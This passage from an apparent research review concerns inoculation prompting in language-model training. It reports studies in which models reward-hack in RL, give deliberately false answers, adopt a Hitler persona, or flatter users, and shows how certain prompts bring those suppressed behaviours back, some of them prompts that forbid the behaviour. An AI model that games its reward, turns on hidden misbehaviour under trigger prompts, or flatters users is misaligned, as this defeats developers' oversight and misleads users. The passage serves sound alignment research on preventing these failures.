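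Another replication found no clear benefit from inoculation prompting. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) trained the small open model Olmo 7B with six different prompts. The model learned to hack under all six, and runs with inoculation prompts had the highest rates on two of the misalignment tests. This is fairly weak evidence against the method because each prompt had only one run and the team had trouble producing consistent misalignment.

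In some cases the hacking itself depends on the prompt. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that two small Qwen models hacked in nearly 100% of cases during training with an inoculation prompt and almost never once it was removed.

Kohonen, on the forum LessWrong, objects to any use of inoculation against reward hacking because it limits how hacking generalizes instead of preventing the model from learning to hack. *Countdown-Code* shows that inoculation can reduce hacking when the model is in use. But the objection is still important in reinforcement learning, where the model writes its own training answers. A prompt that invites hacking can make the model discover the hack sooner, and a model that hacks every problem gets little practice at solving them. A related method, recontextualization, avoids inviting the hack by having the model write its answers under a prompt that discourages misbehavior.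 The model then trains on those answers as if the prompt had permitted misbehavior.

Mallen, a co-author of the Wichers paper, points out that general permission to hack worked in Anthropic's reinforcement learning, while supervised training needed specific requests for the hack. One likely reason is that in reinforcement learning the prompt has already helped produce any hack the model tries. In supervised training the answers come from elsewhere, and a general prompt may not make them any less surprising to the model.

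### Prompts that bring the behavior back

Inoculation does not erase what the model has learned. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions, using a prompt that asked for them. When they then asked unrelated questions with the same prompt, 21.6% of the answers were misaligned if the training answers had come from another model, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them. In a similar experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, including written reasoning in the training answers reduced the rate from 18.4% to 3.1%. Anthropic's training used both the model's own answers and written reasoning, which may be why its results were better.

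Less similar prompts can also bring a behavior back. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues used training data that led GPT-4.1 to identify as Hitler when a question had a particular format. It did so 31% of the time after ordinary training. Inoculation with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" almost eliminated the behavior when the system prompt was empty, but restoring the inoculation prompt raised the rate to nearly 100%. Some of the inoculated models also reached 90% under "When roleplaying, be funny!" Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" brought the behavior back at substantial rates. The results depended heavily on the training run and the wording. With a different inoculation prompt, only very similar prompts triggered the behavior.

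The risk also varies with the model and the data. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) repeated the trivia experiment with the smaller Qwen3-32B and found only 3 misaligned answers out of 721 under harmless prompts, similar to the low rate in the original study.

Developers may find it hard to spot the risky prompts by reading them. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that a prompt brings back more of the suppressed behavior when the model's internal activity under it is closer to its activity under the inoculation prompt. This similarity predicted how strongly a prompt brought the behavior back better than similarity between the texts did. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, negating the prompt or replacing its special marker with English synonyms often still triggered the behavior.

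Inoculation can also make a model more willing to misbehave on request. Wichers and colleagues saw this in two of the six models they tested. One of them, Qwen 2.5 7B, hacked more when told to and complied more often with other kinds of harmful requests. In the sycophancy experiment, however, the inoculated and ordinary models agreed about equally often when the prompt told them to.

### What carries over to settings

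These experiments suggest that a label can confine a behavior, at least in some training setups, but they don't show that the label corrects the reward. Jose and Stastny's models still earned reward for hacking when it was permitted, and a developer who later trained on the same tasks without the permission could teach the habit again.

A developer who trains a preset personality under its own prompt is doing something similar to inoculation, perhaps unintentionally. The prompt is probably more likely to confine a habit to that preset if it describes the habit well. Tan and colleagues found that a prompt mentioning subtle errors in code prevented wider misalignment, while a similar prompt that didn't mention them did not. If the training answers for a "warm" preset also agree with users too often, a prompt that asks only for warmth may do little to keep the excessive agreement out of the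 default personality.

The developer could explicitly ask for agreement during training and remove the request before release. The default might then be more candid, but the preset could still bring the agreement back, since "be warm and supportive" may be close to the removed request in the model's internal activity. None of these studies tested this for sycophancy. To check, a developer could give the model questions from mistaken users under the default, every preset, and custom instructions like those people write themselves. Some of the custom instructions should ask for no flattery, because in the persona experiment even a prompt forbidding the behavior could trigger it.
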